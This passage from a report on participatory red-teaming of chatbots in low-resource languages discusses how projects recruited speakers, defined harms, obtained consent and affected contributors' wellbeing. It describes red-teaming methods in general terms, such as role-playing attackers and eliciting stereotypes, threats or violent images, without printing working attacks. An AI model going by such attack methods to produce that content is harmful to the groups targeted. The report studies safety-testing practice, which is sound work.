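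Tattle's team then had to define sex-related crimes, and found that neither MLCommons' list of offences nor Indian law was adequate. Marital rape is not an offence in India, and the law defines rape as something a man does to a woman. The team therefore added marital rape, acid attacks and caste "honour" killings, among other things, and told the experts to write about any act that they believed was, or should be, a crime in India. When experts disagreed, facilitators noted the disagreement and moved on.

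That rule gave each expert real power over the definition. It works well for writing prompts, since two people who disagree can both contribute. But it leaves their disagreement unresolved for the graders, who need to know whether an act meets the definition.

Tattle's staff also did much of the writing. Of 1,001 prompts on hate, the experts wrote 359 in full. The staff wrote another 223 from stereotypes the experts had mentioned, and produced the other 419 by inserting slurs and other phrases from existing collections into the experts' templates. This saved the experts a lot of time and spared them from typing some of the abuse, but the finished set contains more of Tattle's wording than "2,000 prompts from 24 experts" suggests.

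A government can bring together many more institutions. IMDA, the agency that regulates and promotes Singapore's digital industry, ran a regional event with the nonprofit Humane Intelligence and described it in *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025). IMDA chose cultural bias as the subject and worked with a partner institute in each of nine countries to find experts in fields such as linguistics and sociology. Before the event, experts from each country named its three worst bias concerns in online workshops. India's group added caste and South Korea's added physical appearance, neither of which was among the nine shared categories.

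In November 2024, 54 of these experts met in Singapore. The organisers told them to write as ordinary users would, hid the names of the models and awarded points in a way meant to encourage varied prompts. Another 308 people from seven countries took part online in December. Trained annotators made the final decision on the answers that participants flagged. They accepted 1,335 of 2,209 from Singapore and 1,887 of 3,104 from the online event, about 60% each time.

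The 54 experts came from nine countries, including India and China, so an average of six people represented each country. IMDA acknowledges that a fuller list of concerns would need more experts and deeper research. Participants tested models in English and in major languages such as Hindi, Thai and Indonesian. One model's response referred to the funeral rites of an Indigenous group in Sulawesi, Indonesia, but the programme did not include the languages of Sulawesi.

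### How much contributors decide

Contributors might only supply prompts and labels, or they might also help define what counts as harm. With the most control, they would decide what to test and what happens to the results.

AfriGuard, by Azime and colleagues, has close ties to Masakhane, a grassroots organisation for research on African languages, by Africans. Of the paper's 23 authors, 13 give Masakhane as an affiliation. *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition* (2026) praises Masakhane for starting from community needs and treating speakers as experts. Azime and colleagues, however, drew their ten categories of harm from JailbreakBench and company policies, then added to them after meeting two specialists in African AI ethics and governance. In each language, the coordinator and the three paid speakers voted on the category of each prompt.

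African researchers therefore made many of the decisions, but the paid speakers decided much less because they were checking and labelling text that Grok 3 had written. A locally led project can still give its contributors narrow work and little control.

| Project | Who set the categories of harm | What contributors could shape | Who handled the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| TukaBench | An existing benchmark | Wording, names and places; scenarios, for the writers in Nigeria | Researchers, who released them openly |
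| PLACES | Researchers, with an "Other" box on the form | The subject of each prompt, and new harms described in comments | Researchers, who released the prompts and review requests for the images |
| Amplify | Google, Makerere and local researchers | The content of each query, within set topics | Google and its partners, who released them openly |
| Tattle | MLCommons and Tattle | The second topic, which acts counted as crimes, and how the workshops ran | MLCommons, which put the prompts into its benchmark |
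| AfriGuard | Researchers, after talking to two specialists | Labels and corrections | Researchers, who released them under Masakhane's name |
| Singapore | IMDA, with the experts | Each country's main concerns, and the prompts | IMDA, which plans to build benchmarks from them |

Tattle's experts and the 54 contributors in Singapore had the most influence over definitions. The organisers seem to have made the decision about release in all six projects.

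Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* that local experts should shape tests and then run them, and that developers should report back on what they changed as a result. They write that technology companies currently consult outsiders only sporadically and often as an afterthought. Their main example of a better approach is Samiksha, a set of tests that Microsoft and the Collective Intelligence Project built with community health workers in India. The health workers could tell the developers which terms people use and how long an answer they prefer, details that an engineer could not have found in a list of harms.

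Giving contributors more control has drawbacks. If contributors in each language define harm for themselves, failure rates of 20% in Hausa and 10% in Thai may reflect different definitions rather than different levels of safety. More control also takes more of their time. Tattle's experts could spend up to nine hours in meetings, some of it on explanations and definitions before they wrote anything. A dozen people who control a definition may still misjudge what the rest of their community thinks.

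None of the six projects compared prompts from groups given different amounts of control, so they can't show how much contributors' control improves a test. But the examples suggest that contributors are most useful early on, when they can still change the categories. India's experts could add caste because IMDA asked them before the event. A sensible compromise would be to keep a small set of prompts identical across languages so that results can be compared, and leave the rest to contributors. The "Other" box in PLACES is a simple version of this, though it only works if somebody reads the comments and revises the categories.

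### When a language has few speakers

No Indigenous people or community of a few thousand speakers led any of these six projects. Such a community may have tested a model privately and might have good reasons not to publish the results. The closest published evidence comes from work on endangered languages and speech technology, which raises some of the same problems but doesn't involve harmful prompts.

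Akinode and colleagues acknowledge that they left out African languages with extremely little digital text, because they needed places where they could reliably recruit annotators and check their work. Each language they included has more than 10 million speakers. A rough calculation with invented proportions shows how few people might be available in a much smaller community. Suppose a language has 3,000 speakers, of whom 1,800 are adults. If a third of the adults can read and write it, 600 remain. If a quarter of those are online and know English well, 150 remain. If a tenth of those have a degree, 15 remain, and if a third of those are free and willing to work for several weeks, five remain. TukaBench used at least five people for most of its languages, two as translators and three as separate raters. A project with the same staffing would need all five, and anyone in the community could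 guess who they were.

Even for widely spoken languages, organisers sometimes rely on the same people. One academic at Bayero University in Kano co-wrote AfriGuard and is also among the university partners whom Rastogi and colleagues thank for helping with PLACES.

The other routes can fail too. There may be no university where the language is spoken, and a national institute invited to a government event is likely to send speakers of the national language. A benchmark's entry requirements can also exclude a language. MLCommons has asked Masakhane to work out which African languages are ready for a future version of its test, and one criterion is how well models already perform in them. This makes technical sense, since an automatic grader is useless if it can't read the answers, but it means the languages in which models do worst may wait longest for a test.

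Recruitment usually has to rely on personal trust. *Not always about you* (2022), a paper on technology for endangered languages, describes a professor of Indigenous Studies, trusted by the community, who recruited students to transcribe recordings in their first language. The language had no standard spelling, so community members first had to reach some agreement on how to write it. The same paper shows the danger of depending on one person. A professor who had recorded dozens of hours of speech with elders over the years stopped giving the recordings back, and there were no other copies. In a red-teaming project, such a go-between could choose the contributors, pass on the developer's instructions and hold the only full set of prompts.

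Every project in the table also assumed that most contributors could write. *Not always about you* points out that writing is a technology, and an unnatural one for many communities that communicate mainly by speech. Contributors could say their prompts aloud while a bilingual helper typed them, much as Tattle's facilitators copied in messages from WhatsApp. The helper could then read the answers aloud for the contributors to judge. This would allow elders and others whom the six projects mostly missed to take part. But the helper might soften an insult or tidy up a question, so the project would need to keep recordings and have a second speaker of the language compare some of them with the typed version.

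Recordings bring further choices, which Kemp, Castillejo and colleagues describe in *How human input can help NLP research meet real-world needs in emergencies*, a paper about voice technology. They work for CLEAR Global, a nonprofit that deals with language barriers in humanitarian crises, and their main example is Rohingya, the language of a persecuted minority from Myanmar. Rohingya has between 1.8 and 2.8 million speakers, which is not a small number, but they have little power over what outsiders build. Kemp and colleagues ask which variety a system should serve, who settles the spelling where no standard exists, who decides which errors matter, and whether voice technology works as well for women as for men. A red-teaming project would face the same questions. If a rater marks an answer as gibberish, for example, the model may have failed, or it may have used a variety or script that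 the rater doesn't know.

They also ask where a community's limited time is best spent, but leave the question open. TukaBench gives some idea of the time involved. Its translators took 4–6 minutes to correct a prompt and 7–10 minutes if they also adapted it. At that speed, the 693 prompts that the two translators handled in each language would take about 70 to 100 hours, not counting the time needed to judge answers. About 200 of these prompts were plain translations that kept their Western setting, which would take 13 to 20 of those hours.

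For a community with five available people, those 200 prompts would be the first thing to cut. Dropping them would make the results harder to compare with other languages, but it would give speakers more time for work that nobody else can do, such as describing local harms and judging answers. Reading the model's answers to ordinary questions about medicine or money may also be more useful to them than a long list of attacks, because they would be the ones acting on the advice.

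The community may also have better uses for the time than red-teaming. Its one fluent nurse, for example, could spend those weeks recording health advice in the language. CLEAR Global's *Language technology for humanitarian action* (2024) recommends involving speakers in decisions about what their language data is used to build, and finding out where they don't want language technology at all. A project that hires individuals through Upwork has no way to consult the community on these questions. Each freelancer can turn down the job, but the work goes ahead if any one of them accepts.

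## What contributors and communities can consent to

A Hausa speaker who takes a job writing harmful prompts can give informed consent only if they know what the job involves and what will happen to the prompts. The developer should explain what kind of content to expect, because someone may be willing to write about fraud but not about rape. It should also say who is paying, since some people would work for a university but not for a foreign company or their own government. The speaker also needs to know whether the prompts will be used only to test models or also to train them, whether anyone will publish them, and the deadline for withdrawing them.

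Published ethics statements usually describe the kind of content involved and little else. The table shows what researchers on five projects report telling their contributors. *SEA-Guard* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2026), not yet discussed in this report, describes a safety filter for Southeast Asian languages. The researchers hired 32 native speakers to check samples of the machine-written data used to train the filter.

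| Project | Kind of content | Who pays | Testing or training | Publication | Leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TukaBench | Warning, with the hardest examples | – | "Academic research" on model safety | – | – |
| PLACES | Warning | – | – | – | Free to drop out at any time |
| AfriGuard | List of sensitive subjects | – | – | – | – |
| Yoruba and Pidgin study | Described in advance | – | – | – | – |
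| SEA-Guard | Request to consider how sensitive it was | – | – | – | Free to opt out if uncomfortable |

A dash means the researchers don't mention the point, though they may still have told contributors about it. Azime and colleagues, for instance, had everyone who worked on AfriGuard sign a consent form, which may have covered much more than their one-paragraph ethics statement. But readers can't tell, and a contributor might well refuse to take part because of one of the missing points. All five teams have released at least part of their data or plan to. The AfriGuard and SEA-Guard data are also used to train filters that will decide which requests a chatbot answers. Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic supported TukaBench, largely with credits for their services, and a freelancer might want to know that before testing those companies' models.

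The AfriGuard paper and *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* also thank their raters by name. Some raters will have wanted the credit, but others may be happy to judge hate speech and still not want their names to appear beside it, so researchers should ask separately about naming them.

Consent forms from other AI research show that the missing information takes only a few lines. For *RealityTest* (2026), a study of how people probe whether they are talking to an AI, a UK government department told participants who would process their data and that it would store the data for three years after publication. It also told them that any publication would combine their data so that nobody could identify them. The form for *Do No Harm* (2026), in which mental health experts reviewed simulated counselling sessions, limits the use of their contributions to research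 and lets them withdraw at any time. It doesn't cover whether the researchers would then delete an expert's existing reviews.

### Agreeing to prompts that nobody has written yet

Red-teamers can't review their prompts before agreeing to take part, because they haven't written them yet. Akinode and colleagues could show translators the hardest material and ask them to confirm their consent before starting, because most of it already existed. Rastogi and colleagues had no such material to show the students who wrote the PLACES prompts. They encouraged prompts that looked harmless as text but might produce harmful images, so a student could type something mild and get a violent picture.

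Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) took much more care over consent in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*. They worked with 20 South Koreans from universities outside Seoul, whose graduates face widespread prejudice, and asked them to get chatbots to produce stereotypes about people like themselves. The advertisement warned of offensive content. The researchers then screened applicants for signs of trauma, explained the consent form aloud, and continued only with people who confirmed their consent. Participants could stop at any time and still receive full pay.

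Even with this process, participants couldn't know in advance what they would read. Many built prompts from their own experience. One private tutor had heard that parents in a certain area wanted only graduates of prestigious universities, and had the chatbot play such a parent talking about a tutor behind the tutor's back. Some participants laughed at the first answers but stopped as the answers became more realistic and personal. The researchers therefore also watched for distress during the session, which is feasible for 20 people on video calls but would be expensive for a project collecting 26,000 submissions.

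The screening excluded seven volunteers because they reported symptoms such as disturbed sleep or emotional numbness. That was reasonable for researchers who would be responsible if someone came to harm, but it overrode the volunteers' own judgement, and some of them may have known the prejudice best.

Contributors also can't foresee every later use, and sometimes the researchers can't either. In *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), a study of deceptive emails written by AI, the survey software sent details of participants' workplaces directly to OpenAI. The consent materials disclosed this and described the company's data policy, but the researchers don't claim that OpenAI never kept the data. A contributor who types a prompt into a commercial chatbot faces the same uncertainty. Releasing data openly adds to this uncertainty. Tasawong and colleagues ask people not to use their data to generate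 more harmful content, but their licence lets anyone copy and adapt the data, even for profit.

### What a contributor can still take back

A promise that contributors can withdraw "at any time" is misleading unless it distinguishes leaving the project from removing work already done. Removal gets harder at each stage:

| Stage | What the project can still remove |
|---|---|
| Just after submission | The prompts and ratings, if it knows whose they are |
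| After others have built on them | The originals, and the variants if it kept track of them |
| After training | The data, but the model stays as it is until someone retrains it |
| After public release | The official copy, but not the copies people have downloaded |

Tattle's Hindi prompts reached the second stage quickly because its staff built many of them from the experts' templates. If an expert withdrew a template, the staff would have to decide whether to delete every prompt made from it. Similarly, if three people rate each answer and one withdraws their ratings, the project has a tie wherever the other two disagree.

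Protecting contributors' privacy can also make it impossible for them to withdraw their work. Kim and colleagues removed identifying details as soon as they collected the data, which is good practice, but a team that does this may be unable to find a person's prompts later. The team could give each contributor a random code, attach it to their work and keep no list of who has which code. Contributors could then quote their code to have their work deleted. The team would have to remove the codes before release, since they would show which prompts came from the same person and make that person easier to recognise.

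The consent form should therefore give a date, for example two weeks before publication, and explain that nobody can recall the data after that.

### Asking once or asking again

The simplest approach is to ask for broad consent once. For *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), essay writers agreed to let the researchers keep the anonymised data indefinitely for future research "done by ourselves or others". This lets other scientists check the results or reuse the data without tracing everyone who took part. Broad consent is probably good enough for most essays, but it is less suitable for a prompt about how moneylenders threaten families in one valley, where the details may identify people even without a name.

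Researchers can instead ask for consent again whenever the use changes. *Human-Centered Threat Modeling in Practice* (2025) is based on interviews with researchers. Before submitting the paper, its authors sent participants the draft, asked them to point out any passage that might identify them or their collaborators, and made every change they requested. They also withheld the transcripts, because a person's stories can identify them. When participants read the draft, they knew what they had said and could see how the authors meant to use it, so their consent was much better informed than it could have been at the start.

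Contacting people again is harder with hundreds of contributors. PLACES had 524, many of whom will have graduated or changed their phone number. A project also has to decide whether to treat people who don't reply as having consented. If it does, the second request protects hardly anyone, but leaving them out loses a lot of data. If 60% replied and 90% of those agreed, for example, the project could publish the work of only 54% of contributors. The people it lost would probably include those with the worst internet access, whose prompts may be the hardest to replace.

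A good compromise is to ask contributors for permission to publish at the end of the work, while the project is still in touch with them, and to pay them whether or not they agree. By then they have seen the worst of the material and know how much of their own life is in it. A translator who has only corrected prompts from a public English benchmark probably doesn't need a second request, but anyone who has written prompts from their own experience does, as does anyone whose test prompts the developer later wants to use for training.

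### Whether students and freelancers are free to refuse

Consent also has to be voluntary. The students who wrote prompts for PLACES worked under their own lecturers, and some had weekly quotas. Rastogi and colleagues told students before recruitment, and again at the start, that they could drop out without consequence.

The researchers could make that promise for themselves, but not as easily for a lecturer who may later mark a student's exam or write them a reference. A student can worry about disappointing a lecturer even if the lecturer never threatens anyone. Each university had also promised a fixed number of prompts, which gave its staff a reason to keep students working. None of this shows that anyone felt pressured, and many students may have enjoyed the project or joined for the training. But the arrangement makes it hard to tell whether a student who agreed did so willingly.

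The organisers say they told students about distressing content "based on advice and consent taken from the university and faculty supervisors". A university can agree to host a project, but it can't consent for an adult student. The students may also have given their own consent, but the ambiguous wording adds to the doubt.

A developer can reduce the pressure on students to take part by having someone outside the university recruit them and by not telling lecturers which students declined or left. If taking part earns a certificate or course credit, students should have another way to earn it that doesn't involve abusive material.

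Freelancers don't face pressure from a lecturer, but they may need the money. Research ethicists worry about "undue inducement", an offer so attractive that people overlook the risks. The usual objection, which is right about pay in general, is that a well-paid job gives a poor person an extra option, and paying less to protect their consent would only make them poorer. The greater danger is dependence on the next payment. A freelancer who relies on one client may continue with a topic they would rather drop, to get the next job. If freelancers are paid on completing a task, as TukaBench's translators were, stopping halfway may also mean losing money for work already done.

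A right to leave without penalty helps with part of this by letting someone end a bad session. It works best when they keep their full pay, as in the Korean study. Only one of the 20 participants there stopped early, although five had reactions that led the researchers to recommend follow-up support. Fourteen of the 20 said the session was too short, so those who stayed didn't necessarily feel trapped. But a right to leave doesn't replace lost income, guarantee the next contract, or remove prompts the contributor has already submitted. In a community with five available speakers, one person's departure may end the project for the other four, who may be relatives.

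### When the prompts are about other people

A contributor can consent to risks to themselves, but a prompt about a local feud or a funeral rite also concerns people who were not asked for consent. This is the main argument for community consent, which means agreement given through the community's own decision-making body.

The Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (United Nations, 2007) sets the best-known standard for community consent, which is "free, prior and informed consent". "Free" means without coercion or manipulation. "Prior" means that outsiders ask before they decide or begin, and "informed" means that the community understands the project's scope, risks and duration. The community answers through representatives it has chosen itself, and it can refuse or set conditions. In red-teaming, "prior" would mean asking before anyone fixes the list of harms. A community might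 then accept a test of medical advice but refuse to supply a list of insults.

The Declaration doesn't directly settle whether an AI developer needs this consent. It is not a binding treaty, and its consent provisions mostly concern what states may do, such as relocating people, passing laws that affect them or approving projects on their land. A UN Human Rights Council document applies consent more broadly, including to industry activities that affect Indigenous peoples' rights to land and culture. The Declaration separately recognises a right to control cultural heritage, including oral traditions. Together, these principles can be extended to make a good case for asking before collecting an Indigenous people's stories, taboos or insults. But that case covers only Indigenous peoples, and most speakers of Hausa or Javanese would not count as Indigenous in this sense.

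San leaders in South Africa published a research code of ethics in 2017, after concluding that most academic research on their communities was neither requested nor useful, according to !Khwa ttu's *The San Code of Ethics*. The code requires fairness, respect, care and honesty, and a process for community approval. The San ask for respect for the community as well as for individuals, partly because they have "certain sensitivities that are not known by others". A researcher has to ask the San what these are before listing them in a consent form. According to TRUST, a European research-ethics project, the code says researchers should involve the San from early planning through to reporting the results, which they should share with the San before publication.

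A 2010 study of San genomes was the main reason for the code, according to The Scientist's *San People Write Ethical Code for Research*. The geneticists had consent from the men whose DNA they sequenced, but San organisations objected that nobody had consulted their leaders. Andries Steenkamp, a San leader who helped write the code, wanted researchers to enter by "the door, not the window". The South African San Institute's *San Code of Research Ethics* (2018) explains that the door meant the San's own procedures. A developer that hires one San speaker through a freelancing website would bypass those procedures, however good its individual consent form.

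The Australian Institute of Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander Studies (AIATSIS) published a comparable code in 2020. Under this code, consent is a continuing process, so researchers have to return to people when the research plans change. They should also seek agreement from communities as well as individuals where the research affects both.

Reviewing a project takes time and expertise. The San commit to managing each stage of research only "as their resources allow". A council that has never dealt with an AI company may not know what it means to train a model on a prompt. The developer should pay for an adviser the council chooses, since the council can hardly rely on the developer alone to explain the project's risks.

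### The Havasupai blood samples

The standard example of researchers going beyond what people agreed to is the case of the Havasupai, a people of several hundred who live in the Grand Canyon. They had high rates of diabetes and agreed to a project on the disease. From 1990, Arizona State University researchers took blood from members of the tribe, who signed a form allowing research on "behavioral/medical disorders".

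Researchers later used the samples to study mental illness, inbreeding and the ancient migrations of the tribe's ancestors. The migration research suggested that those ancestors had come from Asia, while the Havasupai hold that their people originated in the canyon. The tribe learned of these studies in 2003, after a member, Carletta Tilousi, attended a student's presentation at the university. Members sued, and in 2010 the university paid $700,000 to 41 of them and returned the remaining blood. Because the case was settled, no court decided whether the original consent had covered the later work.

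The geneticist in charge, Therese Markow, maintained that it had. The New York Times reported in 2010 that Markow had kept the form simple because many Havasupai spoke English as a second language. A long form can be as hard to understand as a vague one. But despite the form's broad wording, the donors thought they were helping with diabetes, and the researchers could have gone back to ask them about other uses.

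Safety data could also be reused for a purpose nobody expected, as the Havasupai blood samples were. A community might help a developer find out where a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, and a few years later someone might use the same prompts and ratings for a paper on superstition or prejudice among its speakers. Each contributor signed a form allowing "research on language and AI", and the council approved the original project, but neither expected the paper. Having both kinds of consent would not prevent this, because the problem is the change of purpose. A narrower form and a duty to ask again would help. Once the data is public, though, nobody can enforce either on a stranger who downloads it, and the community cannot get it back, whereas the Havasupai could recover their blood samples.

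### Who can say yes for a community

Many language communities have nobody who could consent on their behalf. Hausa, for example, has tens of millions of speakers in several countries and no council that could represent them. Community consent isn't possible for such a language, and a signature from a cultural association wouldn't amount to it. The developer can instead consult the groups that the prompts describe, such as a religious minority, and otherwise rely on individual consent.

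Some smaller communities have no formal body that can consent for them, or have two that disagree. Where there are two, a developer could pick the one more likely to consent. It would do better to ask a range of members whose decision they would accept, and to publish whom it asked. If the members don't agree, the developer can still test the model on ordinary questions about health or money, and leave out customs and internal conflicts. It shouldn't set up a committee just to obtain a signature, because that would give the committee power over neighbours who never agreed to it.

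Even where a community has a body that can consent on its behalf, the body's leaders may not speak for everyone. This matters especially in red-teaming, because some of the harms worth testing for occur within the community. A council of older men might reject prompts about domestic violence because it thinks they shame the community, while the women who face that violence want a chatbot that gives safe advice. Relying on the council's consent would then protect its reputation but leave the chatbot's advice to these women untested.

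The Declaration partly addresses this problem, since it guarantees its rights equally to women and men. A developer can also consult women and minorities separately, without telling the council who said what. The council's authority can also be limited to things that belong to the whole community, such as ceremonies or sacred stories. A woman doesn't need the council's approval to talk about her own marriage. The line is not always clear, because in a village of 300 people her account may also identify her husband and children. In such cases it may be best to use the prompt in private testing and never publish it.

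A community's consent can't bind its members, so the developer needs consent from both the community and each participant. The council's approval allows the developer to approach people, and each of them can still refuse. But once the leaders have agreed, refusing may feel like defying them. The developer should therefore not tell the council who refused, just as it should not tell a lecturer which students refused.

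Requiring consent from both the council and the member is harder to justify when the council says no and the member wants to take part. The member then loses a job, and perhaps the chance to report a chatbot that gave their mother dangerous advice. The rule restricts the developer, and the member can still speak about the chatbot publicly. That is a fair defense of the rule when the developer wants the community's insults or rituals, which the member can't offer without involving everyone else. But when the member only wants to report what the chatbot told their own family, the developer should accept the report without asking the council, and fix the fault without publishing the prompt.

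## What writing and reading abusive content does to contributors

Contributors who fully understood what they were agreeing to still have to write abusive prompts and read the model's replies. How much this harms them is uncertain. Zhang, Milton and colleagues (2024) wrote in *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* that researchers had studied related jobs such as content moderation, but that few, if any, had studied red-teaming itself. A few studies have since examined it, but much of the argument still relies on research into other jobs.

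### Playing the attacker

A content moderator reads posts that other people have written and decides whether a website should remove them. A red-teamer starts with a blank prompt and has to get an AI system to produce abuse. In *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) describe red-teamers taking on the persona of an attacker, such as a harasser or a sex trafficker, inventing a way to make the system serve that person, and then judging how harmful the answer is. They may first have to study how such people talk. One red-teamer quoted in the paper suggested the motto "The more sinister your imagination, the better your work." Moderators benefit when there is little abuse to review, but a red-teamer who gets only polite refusals may have nothing to submit.

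Some red-teaming is much milder. A contributor who asks in Hausa whether a powder sold at the market is safe to use on beans is playing an ordinary customer, and a rater who marks answers safe or unsafe does much the same work as a content moderator. The added risk falls mainly on the people who write attacks.

Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, call red-teaming interactional labour. The red-teamer plays a malicious user, anticipates the harm that could follow, gets the model to produce the material, documents it and starts again. Pendse and colleagues consider this a workplace hazard and argue that organisations should protect red-teamers from it, as laboratories protect staff with chemical-resistant suits.

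One main concern is moral injury, the guilt and shame people can feel after doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something that violates their deeply held moral beliefs. Suppose a contributor gets a chatbot to write a convincing threat to a widow who owes money in their valley. A moderator who came across it might be horrified. The contributor may also be ashamed of having known what would frighten her, even though no widow will ever receive the threat.

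### Evidence from moderators, soldiers and a virtual experiment

Pendse and colleagues draw on other occupations, rather than new data, to argue that repeated exposure to distressing material harms people, that taking an active part makes the harm worse, and that this can happen even when the victim isn't real.

The evidence on exposure comes from content moderators. Studies have found depression, anxiety, insomnia and intrusive thoughts among them, and in one survey of 188 moderators, those who saw distressing content more often were more distressed. Of the people involved in red-teaming, raters are the most like moderators because they also read one abusive item after another. But moderators may screen thousands of graphic images or videos a day, many of them showing real victims, while most red-teamers in small languages read text about invented events. The students who wrote prompts for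 PLACES were an exception because they worked with pictures.

Pendse and colleagues cite studies of American veterans on the effect of taking part. Several found that veterans who had killed in war had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), even after the researchers accounted for how much violence each had been exposed to. The comparison is useful because it separates committing violence from witnessing it. But these veterans had killed people, and the slaughterhouse workers whom Pendse and colleagues also cite kill animals, whereas red-teamers hurt nobody. The studies make it more believable that a person's own role matters, but they don't show how large the effect would be for red-teamers.

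Pendse and colleagues argue that red-teaming can be stressful even when people know they are talking to a machine. They cite Slater and colleagues' virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment. Milgram had told volunteers to give another person what they believed were electric shocks. In the virtual version, participants gave shocks to a computer-generated woman whenever she got a memory question wrong. They knew she wasn't real, but their bodies still showed stress. When she communicated only by text, the reaction was weaker but still above the baseline.

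The text version is the closest of these comparisons to red-teaming a chatbot. However, it measured stress during the experiment, and a brief rise in heart rate is not an injury. The woman was also the victim, whereas a chatbot that writes an insult about someone's caste is more like an accomplice. A contributor may feel no pity for the chatbot and still dislike what they wrote together.

Actors are a better match in one respect, since they also spend time thinking as somebody else. Pendse and colleagues describe actors who played patients with depression or cancer for medical trainees and began to have similar symptoms in daily life. But an actor may play the same character for weeks, whereas one participant in the South Korean study by Kim and colleagues made eight attacks in a 45-minute session, switching between characters such as a job interviewer and a blind date.

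Together, the comparisons make it plausible that writing an attack affects people in ways that reading one does not. Researchers have to study red-teamers to find out how many people are harmed by writing attacks, and how badly.

### What red-teamers report

*AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 67 people who moderated content, labelled data or red-teamed AI systems, and interviewed 22. Only nine survey respondents and seven interviewees did any red-teaming. One interviewee had to read white supremacist blogs to learn how people there talk. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the better someone was at red-teaming a model, the worse they could feel about making it produce harmful output. This closely fits the idea of moral injury.

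Later in the same study, 14 content workers discussed eleven challenges that the researchers had identified. Moral injury was among the three they agreed with least. This is a reason not to assume that everyone who handles abusive content suffers from it, but only one of the 14 described their role as AI testing. Nightmares and intrusive thoughts were also rare in the survey, averaging 2.56 on a seven-point frequency scale. But most respondents were moderators or data labellers, and people who had quit because of the work would have been less likely to answer.

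Kim and colleagues provide the best measurements. Their 20 participants filled in questionnaires before and after getting chatbots to stereotype people like themselves. The effect size here is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the participants' individual changes:

| Measure | Change after the task | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Distress | Rose | 1.08 |
| Negative mood | Rose | 1.00 |
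| Awareness of stigma | Rose | 0.71 |
| Esteem for their group | Fell | 0.47 |
| Personal self-esteem | No clear change | – |
| Positive mood | No clear change | – |

The first two effects are large by the usual standards. The fall in esteem for the group is much less certain, with a p-value of 0.049. Because Kim and colleagues tested six outcomes, it would not remain statistically significant after a standard correction for multiple tests, though the three increases would.

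The study had no comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of the stereotypes from the effect of writing the attacks, or from the strain of an unfamiliar task. Participants who found the task more frustrating also had larger rises in negative mood. A group that spent 45 minutes trying to make a chatbot give wrong answers about geography would have helped separate these causes.

It is also unclear how long the distress lasted, because participants completed the second set of questionnaires straight after the task. None reported sustained distress later, but the researchers had excluded the volunteers who seemed most vulnerable. Some reactions were worrying. One participant had a pounding heart and began to accept the chatbot's insults instead of contesting them, and others felt shame or feared for their future. Despite the distress, participants also gained a sense of agency from protecting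 people like themselves.

The most positive evidence comes from a survey of Anthropic's early crowdworkers. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) reports that participants generally enjoyed the work, with comments such as "These tasks are so fun". The survey asked about reviewing conversations, not writing attacks, although Pendse and colleagues cite the result as a finding about red-teaming tasks. At first, workers received the survey after every ten tasks (100 conversations), so people who disliked the work and left early would have missed it. The result does show that distress is not inevitable, at least for reviewers.

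The experts who wrote Hindi prompts for Tattle Civic Tech said that the workshops had taken a toll on them, and that the three on sex-related crimes had affected them more than the others. Many of them dealt with abuse professionally, so experience evidently didn't make the work easy. Tattle offered to pay for counselling, and some of the experts accepted.

### Why use of counselling does not measure harm

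For PLACES, Rastogi and colleagues budgeted for a counsellor at the university in Punjab, and about 39% of the students there used the service. They say this high usage shows how important such support is. It does show that students wanted a counsellor, but not that the prompts had harmed 39% of them.

A student might see a free counsellor about exams, a family problem or loneliness, or go out of curiosity or because a supervisor encouraged everyone to. Rastogi and colleagues don't report why students went or how they felt before the project. The other three universities received lists of advice and resources but no budgeted counsellor, so nobody can compare their usage with Punjab's.

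Low use of support is just as hard to interpret. Gillespie and colleagues criticise red-teaming organisers who concluded that an event was safe because nobody had used the on-call therapists. People may avoid a therapist because of stigma, insecure work or a confidentiality agreement. In the AURA survey, five of the nine red-teamers had used professional support, compared with 72% of all respondents. One interviewee said they didn't feel affected enough to go, and another said wellbeing sessions were "not for vendors". The first may not have needed help, but the second would count as a non-user however distressed they were.

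Project organizers who want to measure harm should ask contributors the same short questions about sleep, mood and intrusive thoughts before the work, just after it and a few months later. They should also ask a similar group who did other writing. Someone independent should hold the answers, since contributors may hide distress if they think the developer will stop giving them work.

### What is different in a small language

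Abuse may feel stronger in a contributor's first language. Harris, Ayçiçeği and Gleason (2003), in *Taboo Words and Reprimands Elicit Greater Autonomic Reactivity in a First Language Than in a Second Language*, tested native Turkish speakers who had learned English later. They measured skin conductance, which rises when people sweat slightly from emotion. Taboo words and the scoldings parents give children both produced a stronger response in Turkish than in English.

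The difference may depend on when people learn the second language. In *Bilingual Speakers in the Lab* (2004), Harris found that Spanish–English bilinguals who had grown up in the United States reacted similarly in both languages. A Hausa speaker who has used English since early childhood might find an insult equally upsetting in both languages. These experiments measured brief reactions to words and phrases, not the effects of weeks of work, but they give developers a reason not to assume that a workload English speakers found tolerable will suit people working in their mother tongue.

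Contributors are often the people the abuse targets. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which members of a stereotyped group rated the same conversations as more harmful than outsiders did. A red-teamer in the AURA study wanted diverse teams but warned that repeatedly seeing offensive material about oneself can have a long-term effect. In a community of a few thousand, a contributor may also know the person whose threats they are imitating or the person who received them.

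When a language has few speakers, there are fewer people to take turns writing and rating abusive content. If a project needs 200 hours of this work, fifty Javanese speakers could do four hours each, but a community with five available speakers would need 40 hours from each of them, or 50 if one dropped out. Akinode and colleagues used teams of about that size for much larger languages, but they could presumably have hired more people. A small community may have nobody else to ask.

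There may be no counsellor who speaks the language. A bilingual contributor might manage with one who works in the national language, but would have to explain why a particular insult is so bad. An interpreter could help, but in a small community the interpreter may be related to the contributor, and a local counsellor might be related to someone else on the project. Pendse and colleagues report that some moderators avoided therapy because they feared traumatising the therapist or thought their employer would find out what they said. Both fears could be stronger where everyone knows one another.

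### Protections and the evidence for them

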